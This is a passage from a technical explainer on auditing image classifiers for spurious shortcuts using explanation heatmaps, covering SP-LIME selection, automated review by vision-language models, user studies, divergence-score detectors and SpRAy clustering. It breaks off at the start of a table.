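An auditor can sometimes still bound the rate of visible reliance in use by assuming that no type of input is more than k times as common in use as in the review population. The rate is then at most about 3k/n, so with k = 10, the auditor needs 3,000 clean heatmaps for a limit of 1%. If the review population doesn't contain the confounder at all, no finite k is large enough.

### Choosing explanations instead of drawing them

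Ribeiro and colleagues developed SP-LIME (SP stands for "submodular pick") to choose which explanations to show people who have time for only a few. The reviewer sets a budget B, the number of explanations they are willing to read, and the procedure selects B inputs whose explanations together show as many important features as possible without repeating themselves.

LIME first explains every candidate input. The procedure collects the results in a matrix W with a row for each input and a column for each feature, such as a word. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the absolute weight of feature j in the explanation of input i, or zero if that explanation doesn't mention the feature. Each feature then gets an overall importance

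Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

The coverage of a set V of inputs is the total importance of all the features that appear in at least one of its explanations:

c(V) = Σⱼ Iⱼ · [some i in V has Wᵢⱼ > 0]

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Finding the set of size B with the highest coverage is NP-hard, so an exact search is impractical for large datasets. SP-LIME uses a greedy algorithm instead. It starts with an empty set, adds the input that increases the coverage most, and repeats this until it has B inputs. An input never adds more coverage to a large set than it would have added to a smaller part of that set, and this property guarantees that the greedy result reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

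This favours rare features more than random choice does. Suppose there are 1,000 explanations and all non-zero weights are 1. A word that appears in 900 of them has an importance of 30, and a word that appears in 15 has an importance of about 3.9. The common word is 60 times as frequent but less than 8 times as important, and once one selected explanation includes it, selecting others that include it adds nothing for that word. A message with the rare word then has a good chance of being selected, unless many other words are still to be covered in the remaining places.

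Ribeiro and colleagues compared the procedure with random selection, first using simulated users. They added ten artificial features to product reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other, but in the test data it was equally common in both. They then trained pairs of classifiers with almost the same validation accuracy but test accuracies that differed by at least 5%. The simulated user rejected every artificial feature that appeared in the B explanations, then chose the classifier with fewer predictions that depended on rejected features. Over 800 runs, SP-LIME led to the right choice more often than random selection, especially when B was small.

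They repeated the comparison with people recruited online, who chose between the two classifiers of messages about atheism and Christianity. Each person saw six explanations per classifier, and each version of the experiment had 100 participants. Most chose the better classifier whether the explanations were selected by SP-LIME or at random, but considerably more did so with SP-LIME. Other participants marked words for removal over three rounds. Those shown SP-LIME selections removed 200 words on average, compared with 157 for those shown random ones, and the resulting classifiers did better on new web pages.

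SP-LIME is clearly better than random choice for a reviewer looking for problems. However, the confounders in these tests were fairly common. For example, ten random messages would usually include one with the word "Posting". The simulated users also recognised every artificial feature on sight.

SP-LIME can select only from the candidate inputs. If none of them contains the confounder, its column in W is all zeros, so its importance is zero and a selection gains nothing by covering it. The same happens if the confounder is present but has too little weight to make the short list of features in any explanation. SP-LIME saves the reviewer time, but the computer still has to explain every candidate, which in 2016 took about ten minutes per image for a large image classifier. And because the selection isn't random, the rule of three doesn't apply to a clean result. An auditor who wants that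 bound as well as the search would need a random sample in addition to the SP-LIME selection.

W is also harder to build for images, because it has no obvious columns. Two messages can contain the same word, but the patches LIME divides one picture into don't correspond to those of another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest comparing patches by properties such as colour, but leave this to future work.

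### Letting a model review the heatmaps

Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, can now read many of the explanations. The usual reason for using them, given in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026), is that most earlier methods for finding spurious correlations rely on human inspection, "which is not scalable". *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a simple version, prompting a model to describe in five or six sentences whether the highlighted area of a heatmap matches the object or the background, and to give a score from 0 to 5.

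Koebler and colleagues built a more elaborate system. It groups the positive attributions in each heatmap into a few regions. A vision-language model, the "critic", receives the picture, the regions and an expert's short description of the class, then describes what each region contains and whether it is relevant. A second model, the "judge", turns this text into a yes or no for each region. The system then retrains the classifier to ignore the rejected regions.

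On the knee X-rays, 87% of the regions that GPT-4o rejected contained part of the hospital tag, compared with 100% for GPT-5 and 42% for the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens in November 2025. If each review takes 3,000 input tokens, reviewing the 199,000 heatmaps that would take a person 14 weeks costs roughly $750, plus the charge for the model's answers. At that price, an auditor can review every available input instead of a sample.

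But the percentages describe only the rejected regions, so they can't be used to determine how many tags the critic overlooked. The tags were also easy to recognize as irrelevant, since a letter at the edge of an X-ray is obviously not part of a knee. The critic could not judge which parts of the knee mattered, so it would presumably have missed a confounder inside the joint. Koebler and colleagues acknowledge that relevant and spurious features are not always clearly separable, and that experts may struggle to put into words what they have learned by experience.

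False alarms add back human work. In the review of 199,000 heatmaps, a class where 1.5% of images contain a confounder contributes about three confounded heatmaps. If the model wrongly flags 1% of the others, a person would need five or six hours to check the nearly 2,000 false alarms.

Plausible explanations can mislead automated reviewers too. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to assess answers to questions about images, varying only the explanation that came with each answer. Ordinary plausible explanations misled the models about as much, on average, as deliberately persuasive ones, and the countermeasures tested gave limited protection. The study did not test heatmap reviews, but a judge that relies on a critic's fluent description of a heatmap could well have the same weakness.

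Automation therefore removes most of the labour, which also removes most of the sampling error within the available data. It does not improve coverage, because heatmaps of pictures without the tag provide no more evidence about the tag when a model reads them than when a person does.

An automated auditor can do better if it chooses the inputs itself. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes a language model that sent its own queries to classifiers trained on data from a stroke trial. It found planted flaws in 96% of blinded runs, but it also listed about ten problems per run for the flawed classifiers and even more for the sound ones, and most of these did not hold up. A purpose-written script also found nearly all the planted flaws. An auditor of such a clinical model has a limited set of patient variables to vary, whereas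 an auditor of an image classifier would have to think of a copyright tag before querying the model with one.

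## Can people spot an unknown shortcut by looking at explanations?

Even when the review set contains a confounded input, the reviewer has to recognise that its explanation is wrong, usually without knowing what to look for. A reviewer may miss a shortcut by approving a model that relies on a confounder, or raise a false alarm by objecting to a model that doesn't. Reviewers have made both errors often in experiments, although the best-known experiment had an encouraging result.

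### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier for telling wolves from huskies. They hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. Then they fitted a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to features from an early layer of a network that Google had already trained. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

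They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight were correct, and the two errors were a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

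| | Before seeing explanations | After seeing explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Nobody had told the students about the snow, so the result is evidence that people can discover a shortcut from explanations. But the snow was easy to see in about half of the photographs, and both errors suggested that the classifier relied on it. Nearly half of the students had thought of snow before they saw any explanations. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the improvement, though probably not all of it.

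The shortcut was also unusually crude, because the classifier used almost nothing except the snow. On a review set without snow, it would have called every wolf a husky, and its poor accuracy would have revealed the shortcut. A classifier that recognises horses properly but also responds to a copyright tag makes no such errors on untagged pictures.

### Models with a planted confounder

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) study a harder case. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag.

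To reproduce this situation, they trained networks on three tasks: judging the stage of bone development from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. They added a confounder to the training pictures of one class. It was a small tag with a hospital's initials, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

They then checked that the networks had learned the shortcut, using what they call the spurious score. This is an insertion test expressed as a number. It takes inputs that don't contain the confounder c and that the network f doesn't assign to the affected class j, adds c to them, and measures how often the network now answers j:

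score = P( f(x with c added) = j | f(x) ≠ j )

Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as flawed if it scored above 0.85 for one of the confounders, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every confounder and class. They could therefore compare the networks' explanations already knowing how much each network relied on the confounder.

They compared the heatmaps using structural similarity, a common index of how alike two pictures look, on which identical pictures score 1. They defined three measures:

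- The known-signal measure compares a flawed network's heatmap of a confounded input with an ideal heatmap that marks only the confounder. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the heatmaps of a flawed and a sound network on inputs without the confounder. A high value is bad, because a reviewer who has only such inputs would get no warning.
- The false alarm measure compares the heatmaps of a flawed and a sound network on inputs with the confounder. A high value is bad, because the sound network would look flawed.

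The table gives the results for the tag across the three tasks. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on its way back through the network, has its own column because it behaved differently from the other methods. (SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the picture.)

| Measure | Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
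|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 |
| Cause for concern | 0.32–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.45–0.68 | 0.68–0.73 |

If a tag is in the picture and the reviewer knows about it, heatmaps can confirm that a flawed network uses it. The reviewer must also ask for the heatmap for the right class, since the tag counts as evidence only for the class it appeared with in training. A reviewer who suspected the blurred background would have had much more trouble confirming it, because its known-signal values were between 0.13 and 0.35 for all four methods.

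Other studies also found that some methods display a confounder well. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) found that SHAP and Attri-Net, a classifier designed to explain its own predictions, performed best and could reliably identify faulty behaviour. In *Attri-Net* (2024), a later paper on the classifier, the researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to chest X-rays of patients with an enlarged heart. The text was clearly legible in the picture that Attri-Net produces to explain the class as a whole. But the researchers had added the text themselves, so they knew what to look for.

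### What the similarity scores can support

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern measure that heatmaps don't reveal a confounder that the reviewer doesn't know about. Their evidence for this is weaker than they suggest, because only one of the four methods, guided backpropagation, produced similar heatmaps for flawed and sound networks, as the conclusion requires. For the other three, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42. They describe 0.2 to 0.4 as weak and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, so by this measure the heatmaps differed enough to give a reviewer some chance of noticing a problem.

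Low similarity doesn't prove there was a warning, either. Two sound networks that start training from different random weights may also produce rather different heatmaps, and none of the measures compares two sound networks. If such a pair also scored about 0.35, the difference between flawed and sound networks would not be due to the tag. A reviewer with only one network couldn't see the difference in any case.

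Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, found a further problem with the cause-for-concern measure by applying it to random noise and to artificial heatmaps from an imaginary ideal method. For a flawed model, the ideal method always marked the place where the confounder would have been in pictures of the affected class. The measure was 0.991 for the ideal method and 0.996 for the noise, although only the ideal method's heatmaps could reveal the flawed model. The argument about inactive detectors and the experiments with people therefore support the conclusion about unknown confounders better than these similarity scores do.

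### Explanations by concept and by training example

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two alternatives to heatmaps. One is TCAV, which measures how strongly the score for a class responds to a concept that the user defines with example pictures. For the X-rays of hands, the concepts were regions that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist and the finger joints. When the confounder was included among the concepts, TCAV detected the flawed network's reliance on the tag or the stripes, but not on the blur. When the confounder was left out, the scores for the other concepts did not differ significantly between flawed and sound networks. The user therefore has to think of the confounder before TCAV can test for it.

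The other alternative ranks the training examples by their influence on a prediction. For a tagged test picture, the flawed network's most influential examples were largely tagged pictures too. But the reviewer has to pick a tagged test picture and then notice what the examples have in common. A popular check of such rankings, which counts how many of the top examples share the test picture's class, could even mislead the reviewer. The shortcut raised this count, so the flawed network looked better than the sound one.

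Training examples can sometimes reveal a confounder that the test picture lacks. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise sheep by a coloured patch that the researchers had added to the training pictures. It then mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. The most influential training picture was a sheep with the patch, and a map of that picture's influential pixels mostly highlighted the patch. This method is useful to a developer who has the training data, but less useful to someone who gets a finished model from a third party. In this case, the developer already had a reason to investigate because the model had given a wrong answer.

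### What 200 reviewers recommended

Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 participants: 51 machine learning researchers or practitioners, 50 others who knew the subject well, and 99 people with little or no familiarity with it. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They saw either SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training examples, or only the predictions. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that the classifier might rely on a confounder. The table gives the median ratings.

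| Participants saw | Sound model, not told | Flawed model, not told | Sound model, told | Flawed model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning about confounders, no group gave the flawed model a median rating below the middle of the scale. Even with the warning, only the group that saw TCAV scores did. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for people who didn't know about the confounder.

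It is fair to call the explanations ineffective if the test is whether people reject the model, but they did affect ratings. Participants who hadn't been warned gave the flawed model a 4 if they saw only predictions and a 3 if they saw heatmaps, while the sound model got a 4 either way. A company that runs further tests whenever reviewers hesitate might have benefited from those heatmaps. The influential examples look less useful because they lowered the ratings of both models equally, which suggests that they made people more cautious in general and didn't help them detect the flaw.

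The result is still much worse than in the husky study, and several differences could explain this. The participants in the husky study were all students of machine learning, and the shortcut caused visible errors. Ribeiro and colleagues also asked the students how the classifier told the animals apart, which probably encouraged them to look for a pattern, whereas Adebayo and colleagues asked for a recommendation. An organisation that wants its reviewers to find shortcuts should probably ask them what the model uses as well as whether they approve of it.

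Experts may also fail to act on an explanation that shows them the problem. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with respiratory failure from descriptions, sometimes with advice from biased models. The explanations for the biased advice highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Without AI advice, 73% of the clinicians' diagnoses were correct. Biased advice lowered this by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the clinicians were trying to diagnose patients, not audit a model, and each saw biased advice in only three cases.

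### Does the order of the explanations matter?

A reviewer who has just seen fifty sound heatmaps might be less critical of the next one. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, published in 2026 by Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, reports two experiments that tested for such order effects with 713 people in total. In one earlier study, people who first saw a system make correct decisions later relied on it too much, while people who first saw errors underestimated it. Another earlier study found that order had no effect on trust.

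Participants saw blurred photographs, each containing a face and a box that supposedly showed which part of the picture a classifier had used, though there was no classifier. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face. In the first experiment, everyone judged the same 40 pictures, and the box was correctly placed in 60% of them. The misplaced boxes came mostly in the first half of the session for one group, mostly in the second half for another, and evenly throughout for a third.

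The order had little effect. The accuracy of the participants' corrections, measured as the overlap between the box they chose and the true position of the face, was between 0.75 and 0.76 in all three groups. People who saw most of the errors early agreed slightly less with misplaced boxes on difficult pictures later. The overlap between their final box and the misplaced one was 0.19 on average, compared with 0.24 in the other groups. Their stated trust in the model was no different. In the second experiment, the participants believed that developers had updated the model between two sessions, and its accuracy in the first session had no effect on how much they agreed with it in the second.

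The difficulty of the picture mattered much more. In the first experiment, accuracy was 0.88 on easy pictures and 0.62 on difficult ones. These results suggest that organisations needn't worry much about the order in which reviewers see explanations. But the participants knew exactly what a correct explanation looked like, and 40% of the explanations they saw were wrong, so the experiments didn't test whether people can find a rare confounder that nobody has described.

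### Traces that a trained detector can find

Toy models A and B showed that a shortcut can leave no trace in the heatmaps of pictures without the confounder. Cardozo and colleagues tested whether networks that learn a shortcut through ordinary training leave one. They replaced the human reviewer with a detector, a second classifier that predicts from an explanation whether it came from a flawed or a sound model.

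The experiments used two datasets of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The confounder was a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, or random noise over the whole picture. For each confounder, the researchers trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models from different starting weights. They trained the detector on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on the remaining 30 of each, using new pictures, so it couldn't succeed by memorising the quirks of particular models.

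There is an information-theoretic reason for using a detector in this way. With equal numbers of explanations from flawed and sound models, the lowest average loss that any detector can achieve, measured in bits, is

1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. D is 0 if their distributions are identical, so that no detector can beat guessing, and 1 if they never overlap. The real detectors often fell too far short of the ideal for this formula to be useful, so Cardozo and colleagues report the detector's accuracy instead. They call it the Explainer Divergence Score, and random guessing gives 50%. The scores below are for heatmaps made with Integrated Gradients, on pictures without the confounder.

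| Confounder in training | dSprites, affected class | dSprites, other classes | 3dshapes, affected class | 3dshapes, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 84% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 90% | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Noise | 86% | 61% | 100% | 98% |

The shortcuts left traces even in pictures of classes that never had the confounder. This may be because a network that can use a stripe learns less about the shape, so it processes every picture somewhat differently. Cardozo and colleagues judge that the 3dshapes heatmaps contained no obvious sign that a person could use, but they didn't test this on people.

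Their results also make the cause-for-concern measure harder to defend. In the same experiments it was between 0.81 and 0.88, which counts as high similarity on the scale of Adebayo and colleagues, yet the detector could distinguish the flawed models from the sound ones, in some cases perfectly. Heatmaps that look alike can still contain the information needed to make this distinction, and heatmaps can also look different for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

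This doesn't help a reviewer who has one model and no reference models. To train the detector, the reviewer would need a collection of flawed models, and making those requires knowing which confounder to plant. Cardozo and colleagues trained and tested their detectors on the same confounder, so the scores don't show that a detector trained on stripes would recognise a model that relies on copyright tags. The reviewer would also need sound models for the same task, which requires data free of the confounder. A reviewer with such data could use one of the sound models instead. If the reviewer does know the confounder, an insertion test is easier than training 140 networks.

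Even if a detector worked for unknown confounders, many of the models it flagged would be sound, because flawed models are rare. Suppose it is right 84% of the time for both flawed and sound models, and 50 models in 1,000 are flawed. It would flag 42 of the flawed models and 152 of the 950 sound ones, so only about 22% of the flagged models would have a shortcut. Combining the results for many heatmaps from one model could raise that percentage, as long as the detector doesn't make the same mistake on all of them.

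### Heatmaps that highlight the right thing

A reviewer can also miss a shortcut because the heatmap highlights what an expert expects. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, using networks that distinguish three types of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI images from 233 patients. They compared ordinary training with a method that also rewards the network for consistent heatmaps, such as a heatmap that flips when the image is flipped.

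The second method moved the heatmaps towards the tumours. The most strongly highlighted point lay inside the tumour in 36% of pictures, compared with 27% after ordinary training. The tumour's share of the total relevance rose from 11% to 18%. A radiologist would presumably have preferred these heatmaps.

Akter and colleagues then checked whether the highlighted pixels mattered more to the prediction. One test starts from a blank or altered picture and restores the pixels in order of importance, and its score improved from 0.73 to 0.78. Another deletes the pixels in the same order, and its score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 (lower is better). A third, which removes whole regions, gave 0.57 for both networks. The heatmaps had moved towards the tumour, but the tests gave no consistent evidence that they described the network's behaviour better.

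Earlier research had found that the type of tumour in this dataset can be predicted without looking at the tumour, for example from the anatomy visible in the chosen slice. A network could therefore use a shortcut while its heatmaps look medically sensible. The experiment doesn't show that these networks did so, and it covers only one dataset, one type of network and one heatmap method. But it is a good reason not to treat a heatmap that matches an expert's expectations as proof that the model uses the same evidence as the expert.

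### False alarms from salient features

Besides missing shortcuts, heatmaps can highlight a confounder that the model hasn't learned to use. Adebayo and colleagues gave tagged pictures to their sound networks and compared the resulting heatmaps with the ideal heatmap of a flawed network, which marks only the tag. The similarity was between 0.41 and 0.81. For plain gradients on dog breeds, it was 0.76 for the sound networks and 0.71 for the flawed ones, so the networks that ignored the tag appeared slightly more reliant on it than those that used it.

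Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, investigated the cause with 4,800 pictures each of cats and dogs. They trained networks on three versions of the dataset. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it was no help in predicting the class. The third version had no watermarks. They tested every network on all three versions. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, multiplied by 100, which is the percentage chance that the network scores a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat.

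| Training data | Tested on confounded pictures | Tested on balanced pictures | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

Unlike the networks trained on balanced pictures, those trained on confounded pictures had evidently learned the shortcut, since they did much worse when the watermark was no longer correlated with the class. If heatmaps reflect what a network has learned, the watermark should stand out far more in the heatmaps from the confounded networks.

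The watermark's importance in heatmaps barely depended on whether the network's training data had been confounded or balanced. Clark and colleagues made heatmaps with five common methods and measured the average importance of the watermarked area relative to the whole picture. This ratio was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent, regardless of the training data. The presence of the watermark explained between 42% and 72% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method and the networks compared, while the type of training data explained at most 3%. Even for networks that had never seen a watermark in training, the area had higher importance when one was present.

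Clark and colleagues attribute this mainly to salience, meaning visually prominent properties such as brightness and sharp edges. The heatmaps resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network at all. The researchers also reversed the colour encoding so that dark pixels, rather than bright ones, had high values, while the pictures themselves stayed the same. Two of the methods then gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark.

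One objection to this interpretation is that the importance measure ignores whether a pixel counted for or against a class, and including that information might have distinguished the networks better. Networks trained without watermarks also did a little worse on watermarked pictures, so the watermark affected their output somewhat, and a heatmap that highlights it isn't simply wrong. In addition, Clark and colleagues used only one type of network and the default settings of each method. They acknowledge that what a network has learned still has a small but statistically significant influence on the heatmaps.

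They argue that salience could also explain why a heatmap highlighted the copyright tag on the horse pictures. Insertion tests confirmed the shortcut itself, and salience can't be the whole explanation for the heatmap, because the neural network's heatmap of a tagged picture highlighted the horse and rider instead. Still, the possibility that salience contributed makes a highlighted tag weaker evidence that the model relies on it.

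A heatmap may also highlight a watermark that the network uses for a legitimate reason. The network might use it as a suppressor, a feature that carries no information about the class but helps to clean up other features. For example, if a watermark covers part of a dog, the network can use the visible parts of the watermark to work out how much brightness to subtract from the fur. Removing that ability would make the classifier worse, and the heatmap alone can't show whether the network uses the watermark this way or as a shortcut.

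False alarms are usually easier to deal with than missed shortcuts, because the reviewer has a specific shortcut to test for. In the experiment with cats and dogs, the heatmaps barely distinguished the confounded networks from the balanced ones. But changing which pictures had the watermark lowered the confounded networks' score by more than 13 points, while the balanced networks' score hardly changed.

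## How does clustering heatmaps across a dataset reveal shortcuts?

A person who looks at heatmaps one at a time has to remember the earlier ones to notice that they keep highlighting the same corner, but a computer can compare them all at once. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), introduced by Lapuschkin and colleagues in 2019, sorts the heatmaps for a class into groups of similar ones. The reviewer then looks at a few examples from each group.

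### From heatmaps to groups

SpRAy assumes that a model produces similar heatmaps when it uses the same strategy. If a classifier recognises a fifth of its horses by a tag in the lower left corner, about a fifth of the heatmaps should have a bright spot there. The procedure usually covers one class at a time:

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture of the class.
2. Shrink each heatmap to a grid of 20 by 20 cells by adding up the relevance inside each cell.
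3. Link each heatmap to the k others that resemble it most.
4. Work out from the links how many groups there are and which heatmaps belong to each.
5. Show a person examples from every group.

Shrinking each heatmap leaves 400 numbers to compare, instead of the more than 50,000 pixels the neural network takes in. Lapuschkin and colleagues got qualitatively the same results with grids of 5, 10 and 50 cells per side. They set k to the logarithm of the number of pictures, which is about 6 for a class of 400.

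Counting the groups takes some linear algebra. Let wᵢⱼ be 1 if heatmap i is among the nearest neighbours of heatmap j or the other way round, and 0 otherwise. These values form a matrix W. A second matrix, D, has the number of links of each heatmap on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Their difference is the graph Laplacian:

L = D − W

To see what L has to do with groups, give each heatmap i a number vᵢ and write v for the whole list. Multiplying out gives

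vᵀLv = Σ wᵢⱼ (vᵢ − vⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all pairs of heatmaps. Only linked pairs contribute, so the sum is zero exactly when linked heatmaps always have the same number. If chains of links connect all the heatmaps, they must all share one number. If there are two groups with no link between them, each group can have its own. The number of separate groups therefore equals the number of independent lists v for which the sum is zero, and this is also the number of eigenvalues of L that are zero.

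Suppose there are six heatmaps, four with relevance on the horse and two with relevance on the tag, and each has links to all the others in its group and to none outside it. Then L is

```
 3  -1  -1  -1   0   0
-1   3  -1  -1   0   0
-1  -1   3  -1   0   0
-1  -1  -1   3   0   0
 0   0   0   0   1  -1
 0   0   0   0  -1   1
```

and its eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 4, 4 and 4. Two of them are zero, so there are two groups.

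Real heatmaps rarely separate so cleanly. If one tag heatmap is also linked to one horse heatmap, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.49, 2.43, 4, 4 and 5.09. Only one is exactly zero, but the second is still small, and the largest jump comes after it. This jump is the eigengap, and the number of eigenvalues before it is the estimated number of groups. A standard clustering algorithm then assigns each heatmap to a group by its entries in the eigenvectors.

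Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of L, which makes the eigenvalues comparable between classes with different numbers of pictures. They also drew maps with t-SNE, which places similar items close together on a plane so that a person can see the groups.

### Four strategies for "horse"

For the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps of horse pictures, the eigenvalues jumped after the third and again after the fourth. Lapuschkin and colleagues identified four strategies:

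- detecting a horse and rider;
- detecting the copyright tag in portrait-format pictures;
- detecting the copyright tag in landscape-format pictures;
- detecting hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding.

The tag probably produced two groups because it falls in different cells of the grid depending on the format of the picture.

The same analysis of the neural network's heatmaps found one connected group, as expected from a model that ignores the tag. Clustering the photographs themselves also found only one group. The tag covers few pixels, so photographs that share it may not look alike, but it dominates the heatmaps of a classifier that relies on it.

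The eigenvalues can also show which class to examine first. A small second eigenvalue means that the heatmaps form nearly separate groups. Among the 20 classes, the Fisher vector classifier had its smallest second eigenvalue for horses. Boats had the next smallest, and the classifier recognised them by the water around them. Comparing the two classifiers' scores would have suggested starting with other classes, such as birds, dogs and sheep.

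People had already found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps, so this was a test on a known case. It shows that clustering can recover a shortcut that affects a fifth of a class, but not that clustering finds anything a careful reviewer would miss.

### The padding around the aeroplanes

That evidence came from the neural network, which had seemed the sounder of the two models. Lapuschkin and colleagues had found nothing like the tag when they inspected its heatmaps by hand. When they applied SpRAy, the class "aeroplane" had unusually large gaps between several of its smallest eigenvalues. One small group of heatmaps showed strong relevance along the top and bottom edges of the picture.

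The cause was a preprocessing step. The network accepts only square images, so the developers had scaled each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the missing strips by repeating the border pixels. In a landscape-format photograph of an aeroplane in flight, this adds plain blue strips above and below, which the network had learned to treat as evidence for an aeroplane. Searching the original photographs for watermarks and similar artefacts would not have revealed these strips, because they were only added during preprocessing.

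To test this explanation, Lapuschkin and colleagues made the pictures square in other ways. They mirrored the content at the edges, cropped the picture, or filled the strips with sky blue, a random plain colour or random noise. On average, every alternative lowered the aeroplane score of aeroplane pictures. Noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it less than cropping or a random colour. In pictures without aeroplanes, strips of a suitable plain colour raised the aeroplane score. The effect was stronger in about 3,800 landscape-format pictures, which need strips at the top and bottom, than in about 900 portrait-format ones, which need them at the sides.

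The reviewers may have overlooked the strips because the network did not depend mainly on them and usually recognised the aeroplane as well. A little relevance at the edge of a heatmap looks like noise unless the same pattern appears across a whole group of heatmaps.

This case is the most direct evidence for analysing heatmaps together. The same researchers examined the same network with the same explanation method, first by hand for all 20 classes and then with clustering, and found the shortcut only with clustering. But this was one shortcut in one network, not a controlled experiment, so it gives no estimate of how often clustering reveals shortcuts that manual inspection misses, or of how many shortcuts both miss.

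The eigenvalues were not a complete guide even in this dataset. The Fisher vector classifier also had a dubious strategy for aeroplanes: it relied on a plain background in the upper part of the picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues could see this on the t-SNE map, but it was much less apparent in the eigenvalues.

### Ranking the thousand classes of ImageNet

A person can study every list of eigenvalues for 20 classes, but the usual version of ImageNet has 1,000. A reviewer would need about 139 hours to look at ten examples from each of five groups per class, at ten seconds each. That is still a lot, though only a quarter of the 553 hours needed for 199 random heatmaps per class.

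*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) therefore extends SpRAy with a score that ranks the classes. The method still links nearest neighbours but makes more use of the eigenvectors. Each heatmap has one entry in every eigenvector, and its entries in the most important eigenvectors are its coordinates in a space where similar heatmaps lie close together. The score measures how clearly the groups separate in that space.

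In one dimension, the calculation compares two sums. If xᵢ is the position of heatmap i, μₖ the average position in group k, and μ the overall average, then

between = Σₖ (μₖ − μ)²

within = Σₖ Σᵢ (xᵢ − μₖ)²

where the inner sum covers the heatmaps in group k. For groups at positions 1, 2, 3 and 11, 12, 13, the first sum is 50 and the second is 4, a ratio of 12.5. If the other group were at 4, 5, 6 instead, the ratio would be only about 1.1. With more dimensions, a standard technique called Fisher discriminant analysis finds the directions in which this ratio is largest. Anders and colleagues repeated the calculation for different numbers of groups and averaged the results into one score per class, τ. A high τ marks a class as suspicious.

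They first tested τ on handwritten digits. For each of the ten digits, they coloured 20% of its images, left all other images white, and trained a network. They then coloured every validation image to see whether the network would mistake other digits for the one coloured in training. Six digits had a high τ. For five of them, accuracy was below 30% on the coloured images, compared with 98% to 99% on clean ones, so the networks had learned the shortcut. The sixth was the digit 1, whose network was comparatively hard to confuse. The network for the digit 8 tended to mistake coloured images for eights, but its τ was close to zero. The score therefore missed at least one network that used the shortcut, even though a uniform colour on a fifth of a class is about as common as the horse tag and much more conspicuous.

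Anders and colleagues checked the ranking on ImageNet by computing τ for VGG16 and examining 103 classes by hand: the 20 with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 random ones. Among the top 20, τ was good at distinguishing classes with a likely artefact from those without. Among the random classes and the bottom 20, it was hardly better than chance, partly because artefacts were rare there, though some of the lowest-ranked classes did contain them. Starting at the top of the list is clearly sensible when time is limited, but a low score doesn't show that a class is safe. The researchers also relied on their own view of what counts as an artefact, and they recorded whether one was present, not whether the network depended on it.

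### What the groups had in common

The groups that stood out in ImageNet included some obvious artefacts and some that are harder to classify:

| Class | Shared feature of a group |
|---|---|
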